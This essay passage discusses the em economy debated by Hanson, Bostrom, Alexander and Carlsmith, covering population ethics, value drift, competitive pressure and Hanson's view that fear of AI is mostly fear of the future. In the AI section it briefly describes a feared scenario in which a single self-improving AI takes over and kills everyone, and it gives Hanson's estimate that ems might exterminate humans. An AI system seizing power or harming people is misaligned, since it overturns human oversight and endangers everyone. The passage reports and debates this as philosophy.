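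The earlier wage example makes the argument more extreme. An em cost 100 dollars a year to run, while a human earned 50,000. If the human has a welfare level of 80 and spends the full 50,000, the same money could support 500 ems instead. On the total view, supporting the ems would be better as long as each had a welfare level above 0.16.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, rightly objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ideas. One is that a single digital mind's interests could outweigh a human's, and the other is that the combined interests of very many digital minds could. The em economy involves only the second, because no single em at subsistence would have a stronger claim to help than a hungry human. People who refuse to sacrifice one person for many small benefits to others can therefore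 resist the argument from 500 ems more easily than an argument from a single mind that needed help 500 times as much.

Because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to set aside some resources for existing humans, even for someone who thinks the best use would be to give everything to digital minds. They say that from a simple utilitarian perspective, once super-beneficiaries exist, we ought to give them all our resources and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They also say that most people would reject a strict person-affecting view, because it gives us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change.

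"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" compares three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to the digital minds. For humans, the paper suggests, it might be over 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. If total wealth grew a million times, for instance, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times everything humanity owns today.

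This compromise is more definite than anything in *Superintelligence* about how to treat a huge digital population. It also answers part of Caplan's complaint, because humans would survive and be very rich while the ems would give up almost nothing. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is keeping the arrangement stable once ems outnumber humans. A universal basic income would fail under unlimited copying, as Bostrom had warned in 2004, and giving every copy a vote would let the ems control taxes and property law. They suggest limits on reproduction, or rules that make a person share her vote with her copies, and argue that human societies would adopt similar rules if people could duplicate themselves.

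### Do Bostrom and Hanson disagree about population ethics?

Judging by their writing, Bostrom and Hanson disagree mainly about questions other than how to value such a population. Both take seriously the idea that new lives make the world better, and neither relies on an average view or a critical level. When Bostrom calls the worst em economies worthless or abhorrent, he is imagining workers who feel nothing, or who feel only drudgery. In the worked example, these workers would be 10 trillion lives at 0 or below, and on all four views adding them would not be an improvement in itself.

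Hanson is confident that the typical em's life would be above 0, while Bostrom thinks nobody has shown that it would be. On the total view, this difference in confidence matters a great deal, because the size of the population multiplies losses as well as gains. Suppose an em's life would be at 8 if Hanson is right and at −20 if Bostrom's fears are right. Someone who holds the total view should then welcome the em economy if she puts the chance of the bad case below about 29 per cent, and oppose it if she puts the chance higher. Raising her estimate from 25 to 30 per cent would move her from Hanson's side to Bostrom's, even if her population ethics stayed the same.

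Hanson and Bostrom also differ in what they compare the em economy with. Hanson rates it against a future without any AI, while Bostrom often compares it with the best use of the same resources. Bostrom would therefore call it a disaster if people who love music kept getting richer but ended up with a tiny share of the world. Shulman and Bostrom think engineered minds could feel far more pleasure, for far longer, than evolution allowed humans to. If the hardware that ran 10 trillion ems at 1 could run the same number of minds at 80, the total would be 800 trillion instead of 10 trillion. The em economy would then be 12.5 times as good as the small world, but its total would be 1.25 per cent of what was possible.

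Hanson's scale allows for a similar shortfall, since he gave the em era only half the full score. The loss would be permanent only if the economy of modest lives lasted. Bostrom and Hanson both expect it to be brief, so on the total view most of the value at stake would depend on who came after the ems and what they cared about.

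## Should people today accept or resist the values that competition would produce?

Bostrom and Hanson both expect the age of ems to be short, so what its people would pass on to their successors matters a great deal. Value drift is change over generations away from what people care about now. Competition among ems would speed it up, since employers would copy people with profitable attitudes and might edit everyone else.

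### What a forager would have thought of a farm

Hanson divides the human past into eras of foraging, farming and industry, and thinks people in each era would have disliked the next. Foragers lived in small bands that moved around, shared food and resisted anyone who tried to give orders. A forager in a farming village would have seen people doing dull, heavy work all day and obeying a landlord. A farmer in a modern city would see people who rarely pray, have one or two children and hardly know their neighbours, though most of us feel no shame about living this way.

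In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted by Slate Star Codex, Hanson says that em lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers', or farmers' from foragers'. He accepts that readers who want to fight the em future may be staying true to their core values. But he asks them to look at it first from its typical residents' point of view, to "see what they enjoy and what fills them with pride", and to listen to their criticisms of us. An em might ask why we let people die with no backup, or leave them in jobs they dislike for forty years.

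The comparison with our ancestors shows that people are often horrified by their successors' customs, so our horror is weak evidence that the ems' customs would be bad. But it doesn't show that such horror is always mistaken. Early farmers were often shorter than foragers, and their skeletons show more signs of disease and poor diet. Farming spread anyway because it fed many more people from the same land. A forager who thought farmers lived badly could have been right, and his descendants would still have become farmers.

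### Why our own values may be the unusual ones

In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that modern values are mainly a return to forager ones. He says farming required people to put up with hierarchy and hard work, and that once industry had made them rich and safe, they could live in ways that felt more natural, such as treating one another as equals and settling problems by talking. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who describes forager bands in which the weak joined forces to stop anyone from dominating them. A reader asked how anyone could know this about people who lived more than 12,000 years ago. The evidence comes largely from foragers whom anthropologists have met in recent times, who may have lived differently from ancient ones.

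Hanson tested his idea by asking three language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods, and to classify each change as a move towards forager or farmer ways. On average, 89 per cent of the changes that the models could classify from the last hundred years were towards forager ways, compared with 59 and 65 per cent for the two previous centuries and 37 per cent for 1400 to 1726. The pattern fits his theory, but the same models chose and classified the changes. If the books they learned from present recent history as growing equality, the models would list changes that fit that account.

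Hanson expects ems to be more like farmers than like us, because if wealth brought forager values back, ems' poverty should reverse the change. Someone who resists the em era's values would then be defending attitudes that, on his account, took hold within the last few centuries.

Hanson makes the point more strongly in his 2009 essay *This Is the Dream Time*. He expects our distant descendants to remember the present as a brief period when delusions drove history. Earlier peoples also had false beliefs, but they were too poor to act for long on those that did them much harm. We are so rich that we can follow impractical ideals for generations. One of his examples is that modern families are small, although evolution would lead us to expect rich people to have more children.

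Hanson doesn't think today's income growth can last. If income doubled only once a century, in a million years it would grow by a factor of about 1 followed by 3,000 zeros, while he puts the number of atoms in our galaxy at about 1 followed by 70 zeros. He then makes the familiar argument that fast-growing groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons will bring incomes back down to near subsistence, "unless strong central controls prevent it". The online essay *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes this condition and goes on to describe an imagined future of endless war of all against all, whose survivors will see our time as an oasis. Hanson expects the same poverty but thinks the people in it will be basically happy.

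The word "dream" makes our values sound like mistakes, but a couple who stop at two children so that they can travel haven't necessarily got any facts wrong. Their taste for small families may die out because other people have more children, but that isn't evidence about whether the taste was good.

### Approving only of mild futures

In his review of *The Age of Em*, Alexander attacked a line of thought that infuriates him. People notice that their ancestors would have hated racial equality and secularism, conclude that the ancestors were wrong, and approve in advance of whatever values come next. Alexander thinks they can do this only because they imagine a future slightly more progressive than the present. He recalled a science-fiction story set in a fairly ordinary future of starships and aliens, except that rape was legal and people thought it bigoted to object. Readers were furious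 with the author for imagining it. He argued that worrying about value drift makes sense only if future values might really violate ours.

Hanson has noticed the same thing. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he writes that in four decades among futurists and their audiences, he has found most people vaguely optimistic until someone describes a particular future in plausible detail, as he did in *The Age of Em*. Then they quickly change their minds. Alexander concludes that their earlier approval was worthless. Hanson thinks such ignorance may have been lucky, because people who had understood what was coming would probably have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world.

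Alexander concedes that our ancestors would be as horrified by us as some of us are by ems, and that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to an era full of people happily working eighteen hours a day. But he asks whether his values might be "provincial and arbitrary" and still be worth any sacrifice to defend.

This position is consistent, but a slaveholder in 1850 could have held it too. It explains why someone would fight for his values without giving anyone else a reason to hope he wins. Alexander's stronger argument is about what the ems might lose. An em whose employer had edited out her ability to love, or to think about anything except her current task, could say she was content without knowing from experience what she was missing.

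Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that Alexander "leans forager" and can see value in people only when they are at leisure. That describes Alexander's temperament but doesn't refute his argument. It also isn't quite fair, because Alexander mainly objected to workers losing the ability to want anything but work. Hanson conceded that it is "quite reasonable to worry about what we will lose".

### How competition wears values away

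Competition can remove something that every competitor would like to keep. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) names this process after a god to whom people supposedly sacrificed their children. In one example, a lake has a thousand fish farms, each earning 1,000 dollars a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm a dollar a month, so without filters nobody makes any money. A filter costs 300 dollars a month, so if all the farmers install one, each earns 700.

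If one farmer then turns off his filter, he earns 999 dollars and the others earn 699. The others are tempted to do the same, and each filter turned off makes the water slightly worse for everyone. If they all turn their filters off, they earn nothing again, even though they would all have preferred 700. This can happen even if the farmers aren't unusually greedy, because a farmer who keeps his filter on while the others turn theirs off loses 299 dollars a month.

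Alexander gave four reasons why competition hasn't already destroyed everything else we value. People have had spare resources, which he linked to Hanson's dream time. Physical limits restrict how far people can exploit one another, since a slave who never sleeps soon dies. Firms and governments have to please the people who buy from them or vote for them. And people can sometimes agree on rules and enforce them.

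An em economy would weaken the first three of these protections. Copying would use up the spare resources of anyone who lived on wages, and editing could remove many of the limits that human nature places on employers. Firms would also have less need to please people if most of their customers were other firms. That would leave only people's ability to agree on rules.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, calls Alexander too pessimistic and suggests that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. In the lake example, a little generosity is more useful when it pays for enforcement than when each farmer relies on his own conscience. Suppose a farmer cares about other people's money 5 per cent as much as his own. Turning off his filter gains him 299 dollars and costs the other 999 farmers a dollar each, which bothers him as much as losing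 about 50 dollars, so he still turns it off. But if every farmer gave 5 per cent of his 700 dollars to pay for inspectors, they would have 35,000 dollars a month, which should be plenty to catch cheats.

This is harder to arrange among ems. An em who earns 110 dollars a year and costs 100 to run could give up 5 per cent of her pay and survive, but one who earns exactly 100 could not give up any.

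### What resistance would cost

Bostrom's solution was a singleton, and Alexander's was similar. Both doubted that a state, even an authoritarian one, could escape the trap alone. Alexander hoped instead for a "Gardener", an entity devoted to human values and strong enough to prevent destructive competition everywhere.

Somebody would have to tell a Gardener which values those are. If a singleton had formed in 1750 and preserved its founders' values, it might well have preserved the slave trade. But Carlsmith points out that people can try to stop the future from becoming worthless without fixing today's opinions in place, as long as they allow the moral progress they would endorse on reflection. Someone would still have to judge which changes counted as progress, though, and with no rival power left, nobody outside the singleton could correct a bad judgement.

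Hanson distrusts the people who would probably be in charge. In *Staying Like Foragers* he describes a world elite that reaches consensus by talking, as a forager band does, and then expects governments everywhere to follow it. He thinks this elite is too quick to see new powers as threats. Of nuclear energy, genetic engineering, AI and several other things elites have feared, he says "we have consistently greatly over-regulated such things". He bases this on a lifetime of examining them, so readers who have reached other conclusions about nuclear power or AI have little reason to change their minds. But anyone who wants a singleton to restrain ems still has to consider what else it would restrict.

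An agreement between countries would require less power than a singleton, but it would be easier to break. If a hundred countries signed and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of cheating, the chance that all would comply for a year would be about 37 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for ten countries. If the governments were run by ems at Hanson's typical speed, they would go through a thousand years of politics in one calendar year.

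The losses from an agreement also depend on what it limits. A limit on copying would keep wages up, and inspectors could check it fairly easily, because large em populations need chips, power and cooling. But each copy it prevented might have had a life worth living. On the total view, holding the population to a billion when it could have been a trillion would be an enormous loss if Hanson is right about em lives, but a great benefit if Bostrom's worst fears are right.

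A limit on editing would not raise wages, but it would keep ems' minds closer to ours. It would allow as many people to exist, so it would be a smaller loss on the total view. It would also be much harder to check, because an edit is a change to a private file. Hanson's idea about secrets might help, since an inspector's spur could examine an em's mind, report only whether it contained a forbidden edit, and then end. The signatories would still have to decide what to forbid. A ban on every tweak would prevent treatment for depressed ems, and an exception for treatment would encourage employers to call their edits treatment.

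Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been arguing with Hanson about subsistence, listed six ways humanity might avoid it. He was thinking of humans as much as ems, and some of his ideas work worse for ems.

| Dai's route | How it would keep incomes up | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A singleton | A world government limits population everywhere | It needs power over every country |
| Strong defence | Countries, towns or even families limit their own numbers and keep others out | Everyone outside can still become poor |
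| Capital | Countries that spend too much on raising people and too little on machines fall behind | An em is both a worker and a machine, so more spending on machines can mean more ems |
| Unlimited growth | Unknown physics, or new kinds of value, let output outrun population for ever | Nobody knows whether this is possible |
| Selfish ideas | Ideas keep persuading people to spend on spreading them instead of on children | People who resist such ideas leave more descendants |
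| Disaster | War or disease regularly reduces the population | Survivors are richer only because others died |

Hanson replied that strong defence might keep incomes high in the countries that limited their populations, but not in the world as a whole. He was predicting the median income, that of the person in the middle of the range. Suppose ten countries have a million people each. Nine stay that size and their people earn 1,000 dollars each, while the tenth grows to 100 million people who earn 100 dollars each. Nine of the ten countries are rich, but about 92 per cent of people are poor, so the median income is 100 dollars, while the average is about 174.

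Dai asked why the median should matter more than the average. He pointed out that if one person had half the world's income, she could save much of nature even if everyone else lived at subsistence. The same is true of music or friendship. Even if Hanson is right about the typical em, much of what we value could survive among a rich minority, provided it kept its property and its tastes.

### The same argument about AI

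In 2023, Hanson extended his argument to AI in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Many people wanted to pause AI development because future systems might be "unaligned", meaning that they would not do what we want. Hanson answered that our human descendants were never going to be aligned either. He argued that human cultures can change enormously and have tended to change about as fast as technology and the economy, which he expects to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times today's pace, ten years would bring as much change as five hundred years do now.

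On the same assumption, the age of ems could change values more than industry has. If the economy doubled every month for two years, it would double 24 times, which would take 360 years at today's rate of one doubling every 15 years.

Hanson then compared this ordinary future with the one people feared most, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. He saw three main differences. The AI would be made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, it would change faster, and it would be less likely than a whole society of newcomers to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader replied that he had left out the part where all humans die. Hanson in effect asked how sure we are that human descendants who changed so quickly would be much less likely to kill the generations before them.

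We can be fairly sure about the values of descendants who grow up slowly among people they love, but less sure about those of ems. The first ems would remember human parents and might have human children, but later ones could be many copies removed from any em who did. Hanson himself put the chance that ems would exterminate us within a year at up to 30 per cent.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson attributed the fear of AI partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change. He accused people who fear AI of "othering" AIs, or treating them as an alien group because they are different. He returned to the subject in September 2026 with the *Overcoming Bias* post *Don't Other AIs*.

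Carlsmith replied in 2024 that the people most worried about AI generally don't mind that it is made of silicon, and that many care about its welfare. He also argued that some differences do justify fear. For example, it isn't prejudice to keep children away from a man who likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power.

Carlsmith thought Hanson moved too quickly from the claim that AIs will be trained to fit into a human economy to the claim that they will have values like ours. This objection is weaker against early ems, who would start out with human values because they were copied from humans, but it becomes stronger with each round of editing.

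Carlsmith's most important argument applies to both ems and AIs. Hanson had asked, in effect, whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to make us more like themselves. Carlsmith answered that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. Even creatures who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would be glad that we hadn't interfered with it. The better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad they had failed, once they understood our reasons. Carlsmith suggests that Aristotle might be. Aristotle defended slavery, but someone might have persuaded him that he was wrong, and then he would have been pleased that his descendants abolished it.

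Hanson can't easily use that test, because he attributes changes in values mostly to competition, accident and new economic conditions rather than to reasoning. If he is right, the Greeks might still be horrified by us after hearing all our arguments, and we might still be horrified by our descendants after hearing theirs. Carlsmith found it hard to see why that should make us relax.

This also weakens Hanson's advice to look at the em era through its residents' eyes. Doing so helps us learn what they enjoy, and it might show us that we had misunderstood their lives. But their approval can't settle whether their future is good, just as a spur's calm can't show that deletion is harmless.

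Carlsmith's test at least lets us judge changes separately. Someone who hates the idea of a spur might decide that ending one isn't so bad, after considering that a saved copy remains and only a few hours are forgotten. It is much harder to imagine an argument that would make her glad her descendants had lost the ability to fall in love because lovers checked contracts 2 per cent more slowly.

Carlsmith called parts of Hanson's critique "uncompelling and implausible" but said Hanson was "pointing at a real discomfort" about controlling what future people value. He used an example to try to distinguish kinds of control. A boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. If we push the boulder towards another button that will create Bill, who is morally scrupulous, we haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

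For ems, choosing whom to scan is like moving the boulder, while editing an em who already exists is closer to brainwashing. Hanson worries that people who resist future values will try to control their descendants' minds. Yet a ban on unwanted editing would stop employers from controlling ems' minds in this way, so he has less reason to oppose this form of resistance.

### Hanson's own worry about drift

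Since then, Hanson has come to see some changes in values as a threat to civilisation. By cultural drift he means change in shared norms without strong selection, as the title of his 2026 post *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* suggests. A company that adopts a foolish way of working loses customers and either learns or closes, but a civilisation that adopts a foolish norm may not find out for a century, and if the whole world has adopted it, there are few other societies left to compare. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson calls the weakness of this selection our civilisation's key problem. He blames it partly on youth movements that change basic values quickly, with little attention to whether the new ones help a society survive.

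Hanson thinks our civilisation will probably fall and be replaced by the descendants of groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, strictly observant Jews. There are roughly 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number has doubled about every 20 years. If that rate continued, they would outnumber today's world population in less than 300 years. Many things could slow their growth, including a shortage of farmland and young people leaving.

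Hanson's worry is partly consistent with his earlier work, since in 2009 he already thought that modern values were badly adapted and that this was a passing phase. His later posts add that the phase may end in collapse instead of a smooth return to subsistence. He and Alexander also mean different things by "drift". Alexander fears any change away from what we value now, while Hanson fears change that selection doesn't control. An economy of ems who felt nothing about being deleted would have drifted a long way in Alexander's sense. It would have drifted hardly at all in Hanson's, because competition would have produced the attitude, so on his terms the em economy might even cure the problem.

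Hanson's attitude to being replaced has changed. In *The Age of Em*, he asked readers to consider what ems would enjoy and be proud of. He could ask the same about the descendants of the Amish, who would presumably be proud of their families and faith and have sharp criticisms of us. Instead he hopes "to save a lot" of the present, and says he has always loved its intellectual world, with its abstract talk about big issues. That is very close to Alexander's defence of provincial values. Hanson could reply that a collapse would also destroy knowledge and wealth that any successor would want. That is a good reason to prevent a collapse, but not a reason to prefer our culture to the one that would replace it.

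Hanson also now recommends some deliberate control over values, though through different institutions from the ones he distrusts. He would have governments use betting markets to predict the effects of their policies. For deep values, he suggests that large political units commit to "sacred goals" that they couldn't achieve if civilisation collapsed, or that smaller ones aim directly at their own long-term ability to survive and spread. He admits these are "big asks".

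The two suggestions would lead to different responses to ems. A small country that valued only its long-term ability to survive and spread would have no reason to refuse an edit that made its em workers more competitive, even if the edit removed their capacity for friendship. A large power committed to a distant goal, such as settling other stars, could refuse the edit for as long as it could absorb the lost output.
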